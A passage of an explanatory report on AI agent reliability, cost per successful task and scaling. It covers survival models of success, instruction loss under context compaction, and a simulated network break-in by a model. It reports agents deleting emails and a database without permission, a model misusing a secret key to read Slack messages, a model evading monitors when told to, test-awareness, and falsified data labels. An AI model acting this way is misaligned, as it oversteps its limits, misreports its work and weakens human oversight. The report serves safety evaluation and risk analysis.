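For an attacker who needs only one success, the right measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. A company that uses an agent to process refunds needs every run to work, so its measure is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. If each run independently succeeds with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$. At $p$ = 50% and $k$ = 5, the same agent has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 3% chance of succeeding every time.

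Real agents are less random than the simple formula assumes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run of a task in the mixed third had a 50% chance of success, the average chance of at least one success in five runs (pass@5) would be 66% across all the tasks, and the average chance of five successes (pass^5) would be 34%. Repeated attempts therefore help the attacker less than the formula predicts. Repeated use also hurts the company less, provided that the company can find out which third each task falls into.

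An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how consistently it answers each question correctly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

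Both measures apply to a campaign, because every stage has to succeed but the agent may be able to retry each one. If a campaign has ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success per attempt, an agent that gets one attempt at each stage completes the campaign about 0.1% of the time. With up to five independent attempts at each stage, it succeeds 73% of the time. The 73% figure holds only if the agent can tell that an attempt has failed and the failure does no lasting damage. An agent that wires money to the wrong account, for example, may not be able to try again.

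### From a half-life to a falling hazard

METR's curve describes how success falls with length, but it doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple mechanism, in which a long task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Suppose the agent has the same small probability of a fatal mistake, $\lambda\,\Delta t$, in each short interval $\Delta t$ of human working time. It gets through a task of length $t$ with probability $(1-\lambda\,\Delta t)^{t/\Delta t}$, which becomes an exponential as the intervals shrink:

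$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}=2^{-t/T_{50}},\qquad T_{50}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

In survival analysis, the statistical study of time until failure, $\lambda$ is the hazard rate. When it is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Solving $S(t)=p$ for $t$ gives the horizon at success rate $p$, $T_p=T_{50}\ln p/\ln 0.5$. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

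The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. People didn't fit it. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of the 12-hour ones, where a constant hazard would leave only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the figure for 6 hours.)

Hamilton (2026) let the hazard change over the course of a task by using the Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis:

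$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}.$$

The hazard is proportional to $t^{\kappa-1}$. When the shape parameter $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. When $\kappa$ is larger, failure becomes more likely as the task goes on, and when it is smaller, failure becomes less likely. Hamilton estimated that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but their $\kappa$ was no closer to the human value.

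In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He changed his mind because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model, and he puts its typical value at about 0.6. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since adding a parameter never makes the best fit worse.

The choice of model makes a large difference away from the middle of the curve. The table shows what each model implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

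| Shape parameter $\kappa$ | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 6% |
| 0.9 | 5 minutes | 2.8 hours | 9% |
| 0.6 (typical model, according to Ord) | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 0.4 seconds | 28 minutes | 31% |

For example, with $\kappa$ = 0.6, the 99% horizon is 10 hours × $(\ln 0.99/\ln 0.5)^{1/0.6}$, or about 31 seconds. A 40-hour task is four times the 50% horizon, so the chance of success is $2^{-4^{0.6}}$, or about 20%. Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard makes it harder for a company to get near-perfect results on short jobs, but makes a 40-hour attack more than three times as likely to succeed.

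OpenAI's workplace figures allow a rough check. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks twice as long. Under a constant hazard, the second rate would be about 21%. A Weibull curve through OpenAI's two estimates has a $\kappa$ of about 0.4. Two averages over different kinds of work can't establish the value of $\kappa$, but they are evidence against a constant hazard.

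Hamilton reads the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go on, though less well than people do. METR's data can't show this directly, because they record whether a run passed, not when it went wrong. Ord had already pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success is 75% on one-hour tasks and 47% on ten-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, 75% success at one hour would imply only 5% at ten. The average hazard falls with task length, even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

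GPT-5's results suggest that this mixing is substantial. If every task of the same length had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks, but GPT-5's runs did so on about two-thirds. A low $\kappa$ is therefore better evidence that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, and only weak evidence that agents correct their own errors.

### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

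A company that handles thousands of cases needs to know the 99% horizon or something stricter, and the available data can't establish it. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's curve on 14 models, and each fitted better for seven of them. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's. But according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows how long the 99% horizon is.

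The curves differ most on very short tasks, where failures are rare. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart there would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, compared with METR's 230 or so. A tester needs about 300 independent tasks without a failure just to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at a single task length. Faulty tasks make this harder, because if a bug makes 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

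A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can greatly change the estimate of how long a task an agent can complete reliably. Opus 4.6's fitted 50% and 80% horizons imply a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds. METR then refitted the curve as if the model had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, which removed a few surprising failures. As a result, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The same formula then gives a 99% horizon of roughly 4 minutes, more than ten times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, though it expects their trend over time to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

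An operator can answer this question for its own task by running the task several hundred times and counting the failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that any claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. A new model, prompt or tool can make the old evidence invalid, so the operator may have to repeat the test.

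### More accurate, but barely more consistent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, and does not rely on a curve. The metrics cover four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions and same use of resources across runs | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ for outcomes |
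| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}/\text{Acc}_{0},\,1)$ |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score | $1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2$ for the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, and severity of any violations | $1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$ |

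Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. $\text{Acc}_0$ is the normal accuracy, $c_i$ is the agent's stated confidence, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if its stated confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

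The study tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents answered GAIA's 165 general-assistant questions and handled the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after faulty ones were removed. Each agent ran every task five times. Further runs used five rewordings of each instruction, a 20% chance of tool faults, or altered data formats. After finishing, the agents rated their own confidence, and a language model judged whether they had broken any rules.

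Over these two years, reliability improved far less than accuracy. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration clearly improved and recent models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. On τ-bench, their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

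The way outcome consistency is scored explains part of its contrast with accuracy. An agent that fails every run gets full marks, so its score can fall as it starts to succeed at some tasks. The scoring is also severe, with four successes out of five earning only 0.36. Because accuracy and consistency have different scales, a slower rise in one is hard to interpret. For a company that needs every run to work, pass^k is easier to use, because an agent can score well only by succeeding consistently.

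A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but point out that current agents are far from perfect. An agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks is much easier to manage than one that fails a different 10% each day, because a person can take over the tasks the first agent is known to fail.

The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. It also kept random variation in the models' output low where the settings allowed, which may have made agents look more reliable than they are in use. The newest models it tested already have successors, so it can't show whether the pattern still holds.

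### Recovering from mistakes

Long runs contain many mistakes, so success depends heavily on whether the agent repairs them. In a simple model, an agent makes an error at each step with probability $e$ and repairs it with probability $r$. It then completes $n$ steps with probability

$$\left(1-e(1-r)\right)^n.$$

An agent that makes errors on 2% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 200-step campaign 1.8% of the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it succeeds 67% of the time. Better recovery can therefore make a long campaign much more likely to succeed even if the agent makes errors just as often, but a test of short tasks would barely show the difference.

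Whether an agent can stay reliable over a long campaign seems to depend on whether it notices when something has gone wrong. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models kept nearly all of their accuracy when tools returned errors or timed out. Such failures are easy to see, and the agent can retry or use another tool. The agents were worse at recognising their own wrong answers. On GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at stating higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and some were worse.

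Agents can be very reliable in long hacking tests and very unreliable in research. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Agents may be less reliable in research because a poorly chosen experiment produces no error message.

Having a second agent check the work helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose one agent gets 10% of cases wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, 1% of cases end up wrong, but if the checker has exactly the same blind spots, 10% still do. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

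### Instructions that disappear

An agent can also keep working competently while losing track of what it is forbidden to do. Replit's programming agent, for instance, deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. One reason agents lose track of such limits in long runs is compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. The summary tends to keep the goal and the current state of the work, but is more likely to omit limits on how the agent may pursue the goal.

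In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that could list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. When the text exceeded 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarised it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025.

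In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). In the 25 sessions where the instruction survived, it deleted emails in 2 (8%). Comparing these two groups is more convincing than comparing behavior before and after compaction, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction, and that message may have caused some of the deletions. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13 out of 100. Losing the instruction was the larger problem, but the agent sometimes deleted emails even with the instruction in its context.

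A larger experiment measured how often such rules survive compaction. The researchers wrote 15 rules, such as limits on actions or on what the agent may reveal, and inserted them into 50 long histories for each of three uses: chat, work with tools and online research. Another language model then checked whether each rule was still in the summary. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the rules. Two methods that did not use a language model to write a summary kept none. On longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Stating a rule more forcefully or putting it near the end of the history helped, but neither guaranteed that it would be kept. On histories of only 10,000 tokens, some methods kept about 90%.

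These histories were partly artificial, because each chat history joined more than a hundred separate conversations. A summary might reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. A second test therefore used 126 rules that people had written in real software requests, along with the histories of the agents that had worked on those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small or openly available, so the rates for the best current models may be quite different.

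Wang and colleagues also tested a fix in which a small language model reads each user message, copies any lasting rule onto a list and adds the list to every summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules in the three artificial settings. When the researchers gave a model two possible responses, one of which broke the rule, it chose the permitted one at least 93% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone. The small model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a company's policy document.

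The experiments measured one compaction at a time, but a campaign lasting days may go through many. If each summary independently had a 90% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would remain after ten summaries only 35% of the time. The real loss may be slower, because a rule already in one short summary is easier to carry into the next. Keeping the list separate avoids this repeated risk, since later summaries don't rewrite it.

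## What does a successful task cost?

Failed runs cost money too, so an agent with a low price per run that fails often can cost more per successful task than a higher-priced one that nearly always succeeds. Price and reliability therefore have to go into one figure.

### From the price of a run to the price of a success

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) calculate the cost of a success by dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the average cost per success is $C/p$.

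An agent that costs $20 per run and succeeds 20% of the time costs $100 per success. An agent that costs $60 per run and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $67 per success, so the agent with the higher price per run is cheaper per success.

This counts only the cost of running the model. Suppose each failure also costs an amount $F$, because it does damage or because someone has to find and discard the bad result. An agent fails $(1-p)/p$ times per success on average, so the full cost per success is

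$$\frac{C+(1-p)F}{p}.$$

If each failure costs $50, the cheap agent's cost per success triples to $300, because it fails four times for every success. The other agent's cost rises only to $72. Even a small cost of failure can change which agent is the better buy. If the cheap agent cost $10 a run, its cost per success would be $50 before failure costs, and it would be the better buy only if each failure cost less than about $4.30.

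An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success. Erol and colleagues keep the comparison finite by including a qualified human expert as an option and taking the cheapest option for each problem. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, small models were the best value for simple arithmetic. On hard maths, models that reason at length before answering were cheaper per correct answer, despite their higher price per token. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer rarely improved accuracy enough to justify the extra cost.

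The formula can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a run costs $10, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives a cost of $20 per success. A company that has to finish every task will pay about $11 for each easy one and $100 for each hard one, or $56 on average. Someone who can give up on the hard tasks will pay about $11 per success. A criminal who will accept any victim is in a similar position, and so may pay less per success than a company using the same agent.

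### Fixed budgets, fixed scores and the expenditure horizon

Cost per success suits tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. On many other tasks, such as making a program faster, the result keeps improving as the agent spends more. In July 2026, METR compared ways to summarise such results. All of them use the agent's score at each level of spending, and some also use a person's score at the same levels.

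| Measure | Question it answers | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | Which agent does best with this budget? | The answer may change if scores are still rising at that budget |
| Spending at fixed score | How cheaply can an agent reach this standard? | The agent may never reach it |
| Expenditure horizon | Up to what budget does an agent do at least as well as a person with the same money? | There is no limit if the agent is better at every budget |
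| Cost saving | How much does it save to start with an agent and then switch to people? | It needs a good estimate of what people achieve for the money |

Most benchmarks report the score at fixed spending, while studies of falling AI prices use the spending at fixed score. If $s_A(x)$ is the agent's score after spending $x$ and $s_H(x)$ is a person's, the expenditure horizon is

$$\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}.$$

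This measure exists because agents usually improve quickly at first and then level off, while people start slowly and keep improving. Unlike the time horizon, it compares agents and people on equal budgets and can include the cost of experiments.

METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight high-end AI chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. To find out what this progress cost, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

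METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend over five days on tokens and on experiments with 32 chips. Training times vary by chance, so METR timed the apparent improvements again. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which put their expenditure horizons at zero. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, meaning that Opus 4.8 made at least as much progress as a person with the same budget up to $3,300, and less above that.

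The progress was small. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes behind 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Running the agents again would probably not have doubled the gains. METR thinks this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, which leaves less to find in a repeat run. If so, the cost of one success doesn't reliably predict the cost of the next.

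The horizons also depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% gain costs a person. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, and at $10,000 it grows to $14,400. The true figure may well be above $2,500, because METR left out about 500 hours that one contestant had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, compared with an average of about 24 hours for the records METR asked about. The tested models are also dated. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and their makers have since released stronger models.

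### Zero Energy: $168 for a simulated break-in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder task that turned out to be cheap. The test takes place on a simulated company network, and AISI calls it its hardest to date. Zero Energy, the fictional company, does commercially sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps. Its defences are much stronger than the weak ones in The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated company, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected the network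 to withstand every public model released in 2026.

The agent had to gain administrator control of the research network, starting without login details and working without internet access or human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, after an unrelated fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

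Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher, so $168 would pay for a little over an hour of that researcher's work. A limit of 50 million tokens, which AISI used for its earlier hacking puzzles, would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded.

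The $168 only approximates the cost per success because it is based on the median cost of a run, not the mean. A few very long runs could raise the mean well above the median. Costs did vary, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Twelve successes out of 12 also don't prove that the agent always succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$, it solves all 12 runs with probability $p^{12}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

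$$p=0.05^{1/12}\approx 0.78.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% at a one-sided 95% confidence bound, or 74% with the usual two-sided interval. The difference in cost is minor. If $168 were the mean cost of a run, a 78% success rate would raise the cost per success to $215. Every run attacked the same network, so the calculation applies only to that network.

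The test differed from real attacks in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. A set-up error gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to be unreachable at the start. Some standard Windows protections were off, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

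These conditions made the attack easier, but other features of the test may have held the models back. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*) because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance might improve it. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

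### Do better agents cost more per hour of work?

GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on the same task. But each generation of agents takes on longer tasks, which might cost more for each hour of human work they replace. Ord argued in December 2025 that this was probably happening, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*

Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost from a task at its 50% horizon, dividing the cost of the run by the time a person would need. If the run costs $240 and a person would need two hours, the hourly cost is $120, however quickly the agent works.

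Ord derived this figure from a METR chart that shows the length of task each model could manage at each level of spending. METR's total spending on its tests doesn't give the figure, because METR often keeps an agent running long after its performance has levelled off. On the chart's logarithmic axes, every hourly rate is a straight line of the same slope, with cheaper rates further to the left. The leftmost line that touches a model's curve shows that model's cheapest rate.

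The models' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, and GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. These prices are for attempts that fail half the time, so with independent retries the cost per success would be twice as high.

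Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest and near their limits. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, models can complete the longest tasks on METR's chart some time before it is affordable to use them for that work.

Ord notes that his chart covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from an older model. He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, the comparison needed to answer his question. His figures show hourly cost falling rather than rising between o3 and the newer GPT-5, which handled longer tasks at about a third of o3's hourly cost.

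Even a high initial cost matters only in relation to the cost of having a person do the same task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's data look less worrying by that measure. Of the rates that Ord quotes, only o3's rate at its full horizon is higher than the engineer's, and that rate depends on the doubtful OpenAI prices.

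Epoch AI objects that Ord included only models that were among the best at release, so his comparison misses how quickly cheaper models catch up. In April 2025, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens. By December, a newer model needed only 5 million, which cut the cost to roughly a third even though each token cost more. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given ability was falling 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

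### The same score for a thirteenth of the price

Epoch AI returned to the question in September, when Roodman and Bye (2026) published *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, counting both the number of tokens a model used and the price of each. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

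In January 2025, for example, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66% a quarter. Two years later, they were falling by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

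Some of the fall may reflect training aimed at the benchmarks. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and that real users save less because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

The price of reaching a fixed score can fall while the best agents become more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports both trends in prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers attribute roughly a factor of three to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and more competition. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once if, for example, computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, so the best result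 costs ten times as much.

Ord asks about the cost per hour of the longest tasks agents can do, while Roodman and Bye ask about the cost of a task agents could already do. As a rough calculation to connect the two, suppose that over a year every task becomes 13 times cheaper and the longest task agents can manage becomes ten times longer, which is about what METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies. The hourly cost of the longest task then rises only if the new task would have cost more than 130 times as much as the old one at last year's prices. AISI estimates that a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, which is far below that threshold.

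On this evidence, hourly costs are more likely to be falling than rising. The figure of 13 is the weak point, because none of Epoch AI's five benchmarks tests agents on long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues included SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair software, and estimated that costs on it fell 4.7-fold a year. But they had only 13 data points, and their 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a modest rise.

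For misuse, the price of an existing ability matters more than the price of the newest one. A 13-fold fall in a year would cut the cost of a Zero Energy run from $168 to about $13, and even a 4.7-fold fall would cut it to $36. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards, to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

### What the token price leaves out

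Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. A 13-fold fall in token prices would have reduced the total cost of those runs by only about 9% to 28%. METR thinks its agents used the chips wastefully, so a better scaffold could lower the experiments' share. But an agent that has to train models or test materials will always have costs beyond tokens.

The price of a successful run also leaves out the rest of the project. In other work, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One model used under £150 in tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, but the whole project cost up to £1,000. Zero Energy's $168 likewise covers only the tokens, not the machines or the people who set up the agent.

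Companies may pay more to check an agent's work than to produce it. Suppose an agent produces reports for $5 each, 80% of them are good enough, and an editor paid $150 an hour needs 20 minutes to check each one. Each report costs $55 to produce and check, or about $69 per usable report. If the agent's price falls 13-fold, the cost per usable report drops only to $63, because checking still costs $50 per report. Prices on benchmarks can fall very quickly without making reliable work much cheaper.

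Attackers can often skip this check, but they need access to a model that will help them, a way into the target's network, and some means of avoiding detection or acting before the defenders do. Zero Energy tested little of this. The security company Irregular did test evasion, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and found almost no progress between two of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 51% of evasion challenges and the newer GPT-6 Astra on 52%, although scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%.

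A failed attempt can also cost an attacker far more than the tokens it uses. Suppose each attempt uses $168 in tokens, defenders stop half of the attempts, and each stopped attempt loses the attacker $5,000 worth of preparation. The cost per success is then $5,336, of which tokens account for about 6%. Halving the token price would lower the cost per success by about 3%. If defenders stopped three-quarters of the attempts, it would almost triple, to $15,672.

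## What changes when thousands of copies run at once?

When runs get cheaper, the same budget pays for more of them. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing some event, $n$ runs produce $np$ such events on average, whether or not the runs are independent. An error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will probably not appear in a trial of 500, but thousands of copies may make it every day. For an attacker who needs only one success, pass@k matters more than the average, and the k attempts can come from many copies running in parallel instead of one agent retrying. The formula for pass@k assumes that the runs are independent, but runs by copies of the same model often aren't.

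### How many copies can run?

If the hardware processes $T$ tokens a second and each copy of a model uses $v$ tokens a second, it can run $N=T/v$ copies at once. AISI's Zero Energy test gives a realistic value for $v$. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or roughly 1,300 a second, counting both input and output. At that rate, a hypothetical data centre that processed 100 million tokens a second could run about 76,000 copies at once and finish about 118,000 such runs a day.

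Making each copy faster doesn't raise that daily total. If every copy worked twice as fast, the same hardware could run only half as many copies, and each break-in would still take 73.1 million tokens. But faster copies leave defenders less time to react to each attack.

Money limits how many copies someone can run on rented computers. At $168 for 15.4 hours, a copy costs about $11 an hour, so $1 million a day would keep about 3,800 copies running around the clock. If prices fell 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimated for the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score, the same budget would run about 50,000 copies a year later. A chip shortage or a provider's limits on each customer could keep the number below that.

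### What 54,218 simulated tasks can rule out

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, includes an unusually large measurement of rare behaviour. OpenAI took tasks its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and removed the agent's last turn from each conversation. GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol then each produced a replacement. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the workspace. An automated monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

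Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off monitoring. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither model received any at level 4.

The gap between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. If both were equally prone to such actions and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. But even the lower rate would produce about 6,300 flags in ten million tasks, and with sampling error alone the number could be anywhere from about 4,300 to 8,800. If customers gave the newer model twice as much work, the number of incidents would hardly fall. In one flagged case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find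 out why notifications were arriving twice. The model took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

The zero at level 4 also allows for a good many events at scale. As with the 12 successes in Zero Energy, setting the chance of the observed result, here $(1-p)^n$ for no events in $n$ tasks, to 5% gives the limit on the true rate $p$ at 95% confidence:

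$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 54,218 tasks, this is about 1 in 18,000, or about 550 events in ten million. To show that the rate is below one in ten million, OpenAI would need about 30 million tasks with no events.

The bound covers only behaviour the monitor would catch. If the monitor missed half of all level-4 actions, the bound would rise to about 1 in 9,000. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to. The simulation also replaced only the last turn of each conversation, so it could miss a plan that develops over many turns.

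OpenAI checked how realistic the simulation was by having GPT-5.6 Sol guess which of two versions of a task was real. GPT-5.6 Sol picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the versions apart. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed such awareness did not shrink the gap between the two models. OpenAI considers the results more informative about use by its own staff than by customers, who give the model different work.

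A small test will probably miss a rare failure. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

### Forecasting from a small test

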